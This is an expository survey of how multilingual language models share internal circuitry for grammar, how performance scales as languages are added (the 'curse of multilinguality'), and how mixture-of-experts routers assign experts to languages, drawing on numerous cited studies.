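Languages can share a concept without sharing the grammar that goes with it. People talk about flowers in French and in Chinese, so a model can use one concept of a flower for both. Grammatical operations are different, because many languages lack an operation that others require. A Spanish verb changes with almost every subject, an English verb adds an ending only for "he", "she" or "it", and a Swedish verb stays the same throughout:

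| Subject | Spanish | English | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | hablo | speak | talar |
| You (one person) | hablas | speak | talar |
| He or she | habla | speaks | talar |
| We | hablamos | speak | talar |
| They | hablan | speak | talar |

To conjugate a Spanish verb, a model has to find the subject, work out its person and number, and choose the matching ending. Swedish verbs don't change with the subject, so a model can't share this operation between the two languages. This makes grammar a harder test of shared circuitry than meaning is. It also lets researchers test whether models reuse components because two languages need the same operation or because the languages are related.

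### Patching heads in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Only Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish never change the verb in the tested cases, and English falls between these four and the rest.

Each prompt resembled a line from a grammar book, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", in the language being tested. The model had to supply the correct form of the verb. The researchers paired prompts that differed only in the subject, for example "yo" ("I") and "tú" ("you") with the Spanish verb "meter" ("to put"). The correct forms, "meto" and "metes", split into the tokens "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", so only the last token differs. The researchers excluded verbs whose forms don't split this way and any cases the model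 got wrong.

They then patched each attention head in turn, copying its output from the "tú" prompt into the "yo" prompt and recording how the scores of the endings changed. This showed which heads matter for agreement in each language.

Gidi and colleagues scored the changes in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the rise in the score L of the ending that fits the new subject:

M_target = L_patched(es) − L_yo(es)

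Minimal-pair recovery uses the gap between the two endings, Δ = L(es) − L(o), and gives the change as a share of the full difference between the prompts:

M_pair = (Δ_patched − Δ_yo) / (Δ_tú − Δ_yo)

Suppose the gap is 4 on the "tú" prompt and −4 on the "yo" prompt. A head that raises "es" by 1 and lowers "o" by 1 moves the gap from −4 to −2, so its minimal-pair recovery is 2/8, or 0.25. A head that raises both endings by 1 has a minimal-pair recovery of zero, because it leaves the gap unchanged. Both heads have a target-logit recovery of 1.

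Minimal-pair recovery therefore isolates agreement, but it doesn't work for Swedish. "Talar" is the correct verb for both prompts, so there is no gap between verb forms to restore. Target-logit recovery still works because changing the pronoun can change the score of "talar".

### How similar the maps are

Gidi and colleagues compared languages within a model by correlating their head maps. With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between languages that inflect the verb was about 0.59. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the subjects and the direction of patching, and individual language pairs varied much more. The similarity extended well beyond a few closely related languages. Correlations were lower and more variable with target-logit recovery, so languages seem to share more of the machinery for choosing an ending than for predicting the verb in general.

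Maps for inflecting languages had much less in common with those for non-inflecting ones. The English maps were closer to those of inflecting languages when the prompts contrasted "I speak" with "he speaks" than when they contrasted "I speak" with "you speak". All six models showed this shift, most strongly Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM. Vocabulary, script and the amount of English in the training data can't explain it, because they are the same in both cases.

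Noise could explain part of the low correlation. When the verb doesn't change, both prompts have the same correct answer, so patching has little to restore. The map may then show mostly small, erratic effects that correlate poorly with anything. A low correlation in these cases suggests that the agreement heads contribute less, but it doesn't show that other heads have replaced them.

The correlations also don't distinguish heads that promote the right ending from heads that suppress it, so Gidi and colleagues examined where the 20 most important heads direct their attention. At the position just before the ending, these heads placed an average of 0.288 of their attention on the pronoun in inflecting languages and 0.177 in non-inflecting languages. This is consistent with the heads retrieving the subject's person and number.

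When the same head ranked in the top 20 for two languages, it divided its attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt in similar ways, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This high similarity is less meaningful than it seems because the rest of the prompt receives most of the attention in every language. Even the average profiles of the inflecting and non-inflecting groups have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

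The prompts label the task as conjugation and always include the pronoun, which ordinary Spanish often omits. A model could have a routine for completing grammar tables that it doesn't use in normal sentences. The study covers only attention heads, although feed-forward layers may do much of the computation that turns a subject's number into a verb form. Because it includes only successful cases, it can't explain why models make agreement errors in languages they handle less well.

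### A number signal common to English and Spanish

An earlier paper, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), traced subject-verb agreement through Gemma 2B, including its feed-forward layers. It used full English and Spanish sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other.

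A single neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network reads much of this signal. It raises the scores of plural verbs such as "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and favors singular ones such as "is" and "has" when its value is negative. It works the same way for the Spanish verbs in the test.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences. The model switched from singular to plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This is stronger evidence of sharing than a correlation between maps, because a signal derived from English changed the Spanish answer. However, a later feed-forward layer contributed more in Spanish than in English and contained neurons specific to languages other than English. The model apparently uses one representation of the subject's number for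 both languages but partly different components to produce the verb.

Two other Gemma models had a similar head, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. English and Spanish are fairly similar, so the result might not hold for more distant languages.

Boguraev and colleagues tested the same idea on 15 languages. They trained a direction a, of length 1, so that changing a hidden state h along it would change the model's grammatical choice:

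h_new = h + ((s − h) · a) a

Here s is the hidden state from a paired sentence, such as one about "the men" instead of "the man". The formula replaces h's component along a with that of s and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The researchers trained each direction in one language and applied it in the others without further training.

They did this for verb agreement, for pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she"), and for sentences such as "I know what she saw", where the object comes before the verb. In all four models, the directions worked across languages significantly better than in the controls. One control kept the sentences but replaced "is" and "are" with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "run", and another applied directions trained on a different construction.

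### A step that only English needs

Zhang and colleagues compared a task that works the same way in English and Chinese with one that works differently. In the first task, BLOOM-560M read that Susan and Mary visited a bar, then had to complete a sentence in which Susan hands someone a drink. Some attention heads detected the repeated name, others suppressed attention to it, and a third group copied the remaining name, "Mary". The model used mostly the same heads for these steps in both languages.

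The heads' activity rates correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions, and at 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. Some heads are evidently active in almost any task, which accounts for part of the overlap. Gidi and colleagues' average of 0.59 has no such control, but it measures the effects of patching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The other task used prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English requires "walked" and Chinese simply repeats the verb. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of Qwen2-0.5B to find out which ones each language needed:

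| Part removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy the verb | Past-tense verb falls 142 places in the model's ranking | Verb falls 202 places |
| Heads that favor the past tense | Present-tense verb rises 83 places; correct verb hardly moves | Correct verb rises 5 places |
| Late feed-forward layers | Correct verb ranks first in 18% of cases, down from 58% | 24%, down from 25% |

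Without the late feed-forward layers, the model ranked "walked" above "walk" in 47% of English cases, which is about chance. The model seems to copy the verb with attention heads shared by both languages and add the English ending with components that Chinese hardly uses. This is consistent with a shared core and language-specific additions. The Chinese result is less certain than the English one because the intact model ranked the correct Chinese verb first only a quarter of the time.

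The past-tense heads may not be specific to English either. On Chinese input, they promoted verbs followed by "了", a particle that often marks a completed action. The heads may represent something that both languages can express, even though the Chinese task did not require it.

### Features for number, gender and tense

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* covers 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. The researchers trained classifiers to detect properties such as plural number or past tense in the middle layer's hidden states, then identified the 32 sparse features that most influenced each classifier. For the same property, the overlap between languages reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

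The classifiers relied mostly on a small group of these features. In Llama 3, removing the most widely shared quarter cut their average accuracy to 64%, and removing all the shared features cut it to 61%. The amount of sharing was similar in the two models, although Llama 3 was trained mostly on English and Aya 23 was built for all 23 languages.

The researchers trained the classifiers separately from the model, so these results show that the model has the information in a shared form, but not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, they set one feature at a time to an artificial value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, tense or gender of the translation without changing the other properties. In some cases it failed, and in others it produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers had less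 effect on the model's output.

Individual units show much less overlap. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of units in Gemma 3 4B's hidden states that responded most strongly to grammatical sentences compared with ungrammatical ones. The units for English agreement overlapped on average by 10% with those for Russian and 2% with those for Chinese, compared with the 1% expected from random selection.

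Low overlap can be misleading, since two searches for the same circuit may give different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that agreement circuits found with different samples of equally common words differed about as much as circuits for common words differed from those for rare words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked for this by splitting the test sentences for each phenomenon in half. The units found with each half overlapped by 66 to 83% on average, depending on the language, so sampling noise can't explain an overlap of only 2 or 10%.

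A better explanation for the Chinese result is that "agreement" means something different in Chinese. The Chinese tests covered pronouns and classifiers (words that go between a number and a noun and must suit the noun's meaning). The method also examines units one by one, so it can miss representations spread over many units, such as the features in Llama 3.

### Word order in translation

English and Dutch put the adjective before the noun, while French usually puts it after. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses such differences to test whether a model determines word order separately from the output language. In one example, Llama 3 8B was translating "I saw the green car" into French, starting from "J'ai vu la", where the next word should be "voiture" ("car"). The researchers then copied hidden states into this run from another run translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch,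 where the next word should be "rode" ("red").

| Layer of copying | Next word | What came from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture | Nothing |
| From 14 | verte ("green", French) | Word order |
| From 17 | groene ("green", Dutch) | Word order and language |
| From 19 | rode ("red", Dutch) | Word order, language and content |

At layer 14, the model's output had switched to Dutch word order but was still in French and still about a green car. The same sequence appeared in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three constructions. In the ninth, word order and language changed at the same layer. But the effect on word order alone was small. The probability of words like "verte" rose by at most 0.10 on average, and by almost nothing in mGPT, the smallest model.

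In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, one attention head had a strong influence on word order. The researchers replaced its output with its average output from translations into another language. This mainly affected the choice between noun and adjective, and mainly when the other language had a different word order. The output language hardly changed. The effect was weaker in Aya Expanse and disappeared in both models when the original target language was German.

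The head's outputs were no more alike for languages with the same word order than for languages with different word orders. A component can therefore have a similar role in several languages without using a common code, although the head that carries subject number in Gemma does use one. The role may be simple, since choosing a word order in phrases this short could mean only choosing which source word to translate next.

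The experiment also bears on whether models translate through English. When Llama 3 translated the German for "red apple" into French, the logit lens showed "apple" in the middle layers, not "red". The word was English but fit French word order, which puts this noun before its adjective. That would be odd if the model first composed an English phrase and then translated it.

### When one language's grammar interferes with another's

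A model that uses the same parts to compute grammar in several languages may wrongly apply one language's rules to another. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models, each with one of 15 first languages and English as the second. Training included English either from the start or only after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 steps.

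The researchers tested the models on 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and compared them with models trained only on English. If B is the set of pairs that a bilingual model gets right, E is the set that the English-only model gets right, and N is the number of pairs, then

help = |B \ E| / N and harm = |E \ B| / N.

The notation B \ E means the pairs in B that are not in E. Help and harm need separate counts because a first language that fixes 5% of the answers and spoils another 5% leaves accuracy unchanged.

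To bring out the first language's influence, Issam and colleagues placed a translation of the grammatical sentence before each English sentence. From about the middle of the network onwards, German, French and Spanish translations increasingly helped the model, while Japanese, Korean and Thai translations increasingly harmed it. The harm from distant languages was greater when English was added to training later, but those models had also been trained on less English, so their weaker English may be partly responsible.

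The influence seems to pass through attention. When the researchers switched off grammar-related attention units, accuracy fell, and the translation's effect on that drop depended on how close the first language was to English. The researchers found no such pattern for feed-forward neurons. A first-language sentence with the same construction but different content was hardly more useful than an unrelated sentence, so the model needed the translation's meaning or vocabulary as well as its grammar.

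### The same operation or related languages

The evidence on agreement suggests that sharing depends more on whether languages perform the same operation than on whether they are related. Relatedness can look like the cause because related languages often have similar words and scripts as well as similar grammar. English head maps are closer to those of inflecting languages such as Spanish when the verb changes, as in "she speaks", than when it doesn't, as in "you speak", although English is equally related to those languages in both cases. Gidi and colleagues found relatively low similarity within the non-inflecting group, which consists of Chinese and three closely related languages, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Similarity was widespread in the inflecting group, even though it includes Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, which are not Indo-European.

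Boguraev and colleagues tested whether directions transfer better between languages of the same family. Directions for verb agreement and pronoun gender did, at some positions in the sentence and in some models. For sentences like "I know what she saw", family made no significant difference.

However, a model may use different components for the same grammatical operation in different languages. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units for subject-verb agreement in 90 languages and found overlaps ranging from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap increased with grammatical similarity. Boguraev and colleagues found the same tendency in all three constructions, at every position they tested.

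A model therefore seems to reuse parts across languages only when the languages share an operation, and how much it reuses depends on how similar their grammars are overall. Language family probably matters mainly because related languages tend to have similar grammars. But the similarity scores cover many traits, such as word order, that have little to do with agreement, and they may also reflect shared vocabulary. A cleaner test would compare unrelated languages that mark agreement in nearly the same way with related languages that mark it differently. The comparison within English comes closest to this, because it changes the operation while keeping the language the same.

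## What each added language costs: the curse of multilinguality

Adding a language should take little extra capacity if the model can reuse existing parts for it, and more if the language needs parts of its own. Researchers can measure this without examining a model's internals, by training models on different numbers of languages and comparing how well they perform.

Adding a language to a model can improve its performance in related languages, since a model trained on Spanish has learned words and constructions that also occur in Catalan. But all the languages share a fixed number of parameters and a vocabulary of limited size, so each added language leaves less room for the others. Languages with little training text can benefit most from the others, while English gains little and still loses capacity.

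### XLM-R and the origin of the term

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues called this trade-off the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). Their paper introduced XLM-R, a Facebook model for 100 languages that learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They first trained smaller models, all the same size, on between 7 and 100 languages and tested how well each could judge whether one sentence follows from another.

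Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which have relatively little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Overall accuracy was 71.8% for the 7-language model and 67.7% for the 100-language model.

Conneau and colleagues then made the models wider as they added languages, with hidden states of 768 numbers for 7 languages, 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still did worse. They attributed this to its vocabulary, because all three models had 150,000 tokens, which left fewer per language in the 100-language model. In another test, they enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, so the parameters were more useful in the vocabulary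 than in the rest of the network.

The results also depended on how often each language appeared in training. Conneau and colleagues chose to sample each language in proportion to the amount of its text raised to the power 0.3. A language with a thousand times as much text as another then appears only about eight times as often. A higher exponent improved performance on English and French but reduced it on Swahili and Urdu, and a lower one did the reverse.

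### Which languages help each other

Later work has measured both sides of the trade-off on larger models. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To find out how much a source language s helps a target language t, they compared a model trained only on t with one trained on equal parts of both:

score(s → t) = (2d − b) / d

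Here d is the number of tokens the single-language model trained on (42 billion in the main test), and b is the total number the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss in the target language t. Loss is normally the logarithm of perplexity. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the score is 0, meaning the source language neither helped nor hurt. The score is 0.5 if it needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

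The researchers measured about 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from a test that took less compute, in which they trained an existing multilingual model further on one language. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so most languages slowed each other down, though less when they shared a script. Some pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with all the others.

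The help is often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it gained in return, although pairs with the same script and family tended to benefit about equally. Larger models also showed less interference between poorly matched languages such as English and Chinese, as one would expect if languages compete for capacity.

Relatedness may matter less when a language has enough text of its own. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages, with either English or Russian as the main language. English and Russian were about equally useful to the smaller languages until the main language made up more than half of the training data. At 60% and above, Russian was slightly better. Using both worked best.

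### The ATLAS scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Longpre and colleagues extended a standard one to include the number of languages:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Loss in one of the languages |
| L∞ | Loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data |
| K | Number of training languages, all with equal shares of the data |
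| N | Number of parameters |
| D | Number of training tokens in the language |
| A, B | Constants that set the size of the two terms |
| α, β | How quickly loss falls as the model or the data grows |
| φ | How much the shortage of parameters worsens as languages are added |
| ψ | How the need for data in each language changes as languages are added |

With one language, K is 1 and the formula reduces to the standard law. Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on up to 50 languages and found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that each added language increases the loss caused by the model's limited size. The negative ψ means that the model needs less text in each language when it also learns from others.

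Suppose a developer doubles the number of languages, K, and wants to keep the loss in each language unchanged. Doubling K multiplies the parameter term by 2^0.11, or about 1.08. To cancel this increase, N^α has to grow by 8%, so the model size N has to grow by a factor of 2^(φ/α), which is an increase of more than 8%.

In a worked example, Longpre and colleagues calculate that quadrupling the number of languages requires 1.4 times as many parameters. Each doubling therefore requires √1.4, or about 1.18, times as many, which implies an α of about 0.45. If the same factor per doubling applied from 1 language to 50, the model would have to be about 2.6 times as large.

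The total amount of training text has to grow much faster than the model, by a factor of 2.74 for four times as many languages, or about 1.66 for each doubling. Each language needs about 17% less text per doubling, but the new languages need text too. Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of text, so it almost doubles each time the number of languages doubles. Most of that increase comes from the additional text rather than the larger model.

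The calculation assumes equal amounts of training data in every language, and the formula does not account for repeated text. Few languages have as much text as English or Chinese, so a developer who wanted equal shares would have to train on the same documents many times in a language such as Swahili.

### Why some experiments find no curse

Foroutan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always with 40% English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 languages. In one series, each language's share was proportional to the amount of text available. In the other, they made the shares more even, which gave rarer languages more.

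| Number of languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, more even shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With natural shares, adding 375 languages had no effect on English. With more even shares, its loss rose by 0.032, or about 3% in perplexity. Loss in the other languages was also stable with natural shares, and rose by up to about 0.1 with more even ones. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that there is no significant curse of multilinguality at this scale.

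However, a stable loss is weak evidence against the curse when languages keep their natural shares of the data. The 400 languages were the most common in the dataset, so the last few hundred presumably added very little text and barely changed the training of the others. English also had the same 40 billion tokens in every run. The result shows that a developer can add small amounts of many rare languages with little harm to the common ones, but not that the model learned the rare languages well.

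Whether adding languages appears to hurt performance also depends on what researchers hold fixed. If they keep the total amount of text the same, more languages means less text for each. Sixty billion tokens split equally gives 2.4 billion per language with 25 languages, but only 150 million with 400. Performance could fall for that reason alone, even in a model with unlimited capacity. If researchers keep the amount of text per language the same, a fall in performance is better evidence that the languages interfere with each other. But the model with more languages also trains on more text overall, which may hide some of the interference.

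Foroutan and colleagues tried both designs when they varied the amount of English in a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss in the other languages began to rise once English made up more than about 40% of the text. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, it could reach 60% of the text without raising that loss. The rise in the first design therefore came from removing text in the other languages, and English itself did not seem to interfere with them.

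The researchers ran a similar check on the 3-billion-parameter models, keeping the amount of text in the existing languages the same when they added new ones. With the text split more evenly among languages, the loss still rose, but less than before. They suggest that low-quality text in rare languages caused the remaining increase. This is plausible, but they did not vary text quality separately, and a shortage of parameters could have the same effect.

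These results are compatible with ATLAS, which gave every language an equal share and still found only a mild shortage of parameters.

### How much room shared concepts need

In principle, as the introduction mentioned, shared meanings take up little extra room. The proof in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, published in August 2026, concerns an ideal space in which every concept has one vector per language. The space has to meet three conditions:

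- Within each language, concepts must have the same order of similarity as in a reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", then "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "bellen".
- A word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept, in any language.
- All the vectors must stay at least a fixed angle apart, which rules out putting "dog" and "Hund" at the same point.

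The proof builds such a space by giving each concept a vector and each language an offset, with concepts and languages in separate dimensions. "Hund" is the dog vector joined to the German offset. If both parts have the same length, the similarity of two words is the average of their concept similarity and their language similarity. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a concept similarity of 0.6, and English and German have a language similarity of 0.8. "Dog" and "Hund" score (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, "dog" and "cat" score (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, and "dog" and "Katze" score (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. "Dog" is therefore closest to its translation, and "Hund" and "Katze" score 0.8, the same as "dog" and "cat".

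Each new language needs only a new offset that isn't too close to the others. The number of directions that can be at least a fixed angle apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, about as many as exist, and Gemma 3 4B already has 2,560 dimensions. The proof also shows that the number of dimensions can't grow more slowly than logarithmically in any space that meets the conditions.

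The result assumes that all languages have the same concepts with the same relations between them. Concepts found in only one language would need more room. The result also covers only the number of dimensions, but a model needs parameters to recognise each language's words, apply its grammar and produce its text. And even if a good arrangement exists, training may not find it.

In practice, training often doesn't. The same paper reports experiments with small four-layer models trained on up to 100 languages. The researchers varied three things: whether the total amount of text was fixed or grew with the number of languages, whether the languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the evaluation covered all the languages or the same ten. In four of the eight combinations, similarities within languages and alignment between them both deteriorated as languages were added. In the other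 four, at least one measure stayed stable or improved. These were generally the combinations in which the evaluated languages kept plenty of text. All the models had the same number of dimensions, so a lack of dimensions can't explain why only some got worse.

### More parameters without more computation

Adding languages harms larger models less, but larger models need more computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of this extra computation. It replaces each feed-forward network with several alternatives, called experts, and a small component called a router selects which of them to use for each token. The model can therefore store many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

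Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (October 2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, measured how this affects the performance a model loses when languages are added. They trained 64 models with 93 to 590 million active parameters and 1 to 32 experts, on 1 to 200 languages. They compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200 by measuring the loss in the same 12 languages, after both had trained on the same amount of text in each of the 12.

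| Experts | Increase in loss from 12 to 200 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

With one expert, the additional languages raised perplexity by about 8%. With 32 experts, they raised it by a little over 1%, which is an 83% smaller increase. Repeating part of the experiment from different random starting points gave reductions of 66 to 84%. The 32-expert models stored 7 to 17 times as many parameters as the single-expert ones, so the improvement took little extra computation but much more memory.

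In the largest models, the penalty appeared only later in training. At first, training on 200 languages gave a lower loss in the 12 shared languages than training on those 12 alone. This is probably because other languages help most when the model has seen little text in a given language, and compete for capacity once it has seen more. But the 200-language model had also processed much more text in total when the two were compared, because each language makes up a smaller share of its training mixture. This could account for some of its early lead.

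Averages can also hide worse performance in individual languages. Dag and colleagues calculated the compute needed to expand a 32-expert model from 50 languages to 200. Restoring the original 50 languages' average loss required 1.92 times as much compute, but 32 of those languages were still worse off than before. Making the model at least as good in all 50 required 2.32 times as much. Both figures are well below the 3.8 times that ATLAS gives for quadrupling the number of languages. Much of the difference is probably due to sampling, since the ATLAS figure is for equal shares, while most of the 150 new languages here were rare and got small shares.

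### Models without a vocabulary

Conneau and colleagues attributed part of the curse to the vocabulary, and later evidence supports them. Longpre and colleagues trained models on a single language with a vocabulary made for many. The multilingual vocabulary alone made training less efficient, especially for English, because many of the tokens were useless to the model.

Pixel language models process text as an image cut into small patches, so they have no tokens. If competition for tokens were the whole problem, adding languages should not harm them. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 4, 8 and 16 languages, with the same amount of text and computation for each language.

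Performance in the four languages that all the models shared (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) fell on all five benchmarks when the number of languages rose from 4 to 16. Their average score on a topic-classification test dropped from 84.2 to 80.9. A model with 307 million parameters instead of 86 million scored 84.7 with all 16 languages, and it beat every smaller pixel model on all five benchmarks. Competition for parameters is therefore enough to cause the curse, even in models without a vocabulary.

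Kesen and colleagues also compared two ways of going from four languages to eight. Adding four languages in the Latin alphabet hurt the original four about as much as adding four in new scripts. This is surprising given how much a shared script helped in ATLAS. Part of that benefit may come from shared tokens, which a pixel model doesn't have. But each pixel model was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

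### What the cost suggests about internal design

The ATLAS formula lets us compare the measured effect of adding languages with the designs described at the start. If every language had its own module, each would have only N/K parameters. The parameter term would then be A/(N/K)^α = A · K^α/N^α, so φ would equal α. If all languages used the same parameters in the same way, K would have no effect and φ would be zero.

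| Design | φ | Growth in model size when languages double | Growth from 1 language to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | About 0.45 (equal to α) | 2 times | 50 times |
| ATLAS measurement | 0.11 | 1.18 times | 2.6 times |
| Complete sharing | 0 | None | None |

The measured value is much closer to complete sharing than to separate modules, though this is an inference from the formula that Longpre and colleagues do not draw. Fully separate modules are therefore unlikely in these models, since 50 of them could hardly fit into 2.6 times the space of one without a loss in quality. The value is much weaker evidence about what the languages share.

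By contrast, the models discussed in the introduction did divide their capacity among languages when translating out of English. Producing text in many languages may require more language-specific capacity than the ATLAS average suggests.

The parameters of the ATLAS models also include the table that assigns a vector to each token, which accounts for more than 8 million of the smallest model's roughly 9 million parameters. The fitted exponent therefore reflects competition for space in that table as well as in the layers that process the vectors.

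Loss can also stay low if a large model has enough spare capacity to store a separate copy of the same procedure for each of several languages, in which case its loss would be no higher than with one shared copy. Conversely, loss can rise despite spare capacity if training on one language disrupts what the model has learned from another. The mixture-of-experts results are similarly ambiguous, because extra experts would reduce the penalty whether the languages moved into separate experts or all used a larger shared pool.

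Kesen and colleagues tested whether their models represented a sentence more like its translation than like a different sentence. In the last layer, this alignment was strongest in the 4-language model and weakest in the 16-language one. The pixel models with more languages performed worse in the original four and also represented them less alike, although the experiment can't show whether the weaker alignment caused the worse performance. Better performance didn't always come with stronger alignment, since the larger model had the best scores of all but its alignment in the last layer was no better than that of the smaller 16-language model.

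## Multilingual models built from separate modules

Adding languages places only a modest demand on an ordinary model's capacity, which suggests that the model doesn't keep a complete module for each one. But this may be because training fails to divide a single network into modules. A mixture-of-experts model already has separate modules, its experts, so it could reserve some for French and others for Chinese. Researchers can check this by recording which experts the model uses for each language.

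### Which experts each language uses

The router that picks the experts for each token is a matrix P, which turns the hidden state h into one score per expert. The layer then runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by w:

g = P h

output = Σ w_e · FFN_e(h), summed over the K chosen experts

OLMoE, a small open model that appears in several of these studies, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per token. The attention heads process every token, so languages would still share them even if each language had its own experts.

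In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B route English sentences and their translations into 12 languages. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens. This gives a profile q for the English sentence and a profile r for its translation, which they compared with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

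JSD(q, r) = ½ Σ q log(q/m) + ½ Σ r log(r/m), where m = (q + r)/2

With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for sentences with no experts in common. If English splits 75 to 25 between two experts and Turkish splits 25 to 75, the score is about 0.19. Bandarkar and colleagues also corrected for routers concentrating on fewer experts in later layers.

Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle, the same pattern seen in sparse features. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. OLMoE, whose training text is mostly English, showed it for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts for every language in its first layer, and the researchers could not explain why.

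In the middle layers, the languages in which a model scored highest on a reading test had the most English-like routing. The correlation between test accuracy and divergence from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS. Routing for Bambara, in which the models did little better than guessing, was very different from English routing in every layer. A shortage of training text could cause both the divergent routing and the low accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

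Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same profile across layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also found that languages that share a family or script, such as Russian and Ukrainian, use similar experts. Chinese and Japanese do too, although they are unrelated, so shared characters probably explain part of the pattern.

A later experiment supports that explanation. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, trained OLMoE further on 35 billion tokens, split equally among seven languages. In the last layer, how similarly two languages were routed correlated much more strongly with the share of tokens they have in common (an absolute rank correlation of 0.56) than with language family (0.11). Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of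 their tokens, had similar routing. English and Dutch, which share only about 9%, were routed differently even though both are Germanic.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that with balanced training data, the languages other than English spread over more experts, and only the last layers became clearly more specialised. They had expected balanced data to separate the languages. Routing differed least between languages in the first layer, so language-specific early experts are not a general feature of these models.

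### Switching off a language's experts

Chen and colleagues called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's use across the ten languages they compared. English and Chinese, the main training languages, had the most exclusive experts. German, French and four other well-resourced languages had very few, while Bengali and Swahili had more exclusive experts but worse performance. The researchers suggest that Bengali and Swahili have poorer access to the shared experts. The choice of languages may also affect the counts, because an expert used for both German and French can fail to qualify as exclusive to either, while Bengali has no close relative among the ten.

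To find out what these experts do, Chen and colleagues prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts while the model solved maths problems in that language. The averages cover eight languages:

| Layers without exclusive experts | Correct answers | Score for answering in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9 |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0 |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6 |
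| Late | 78.4% | 56.9 |

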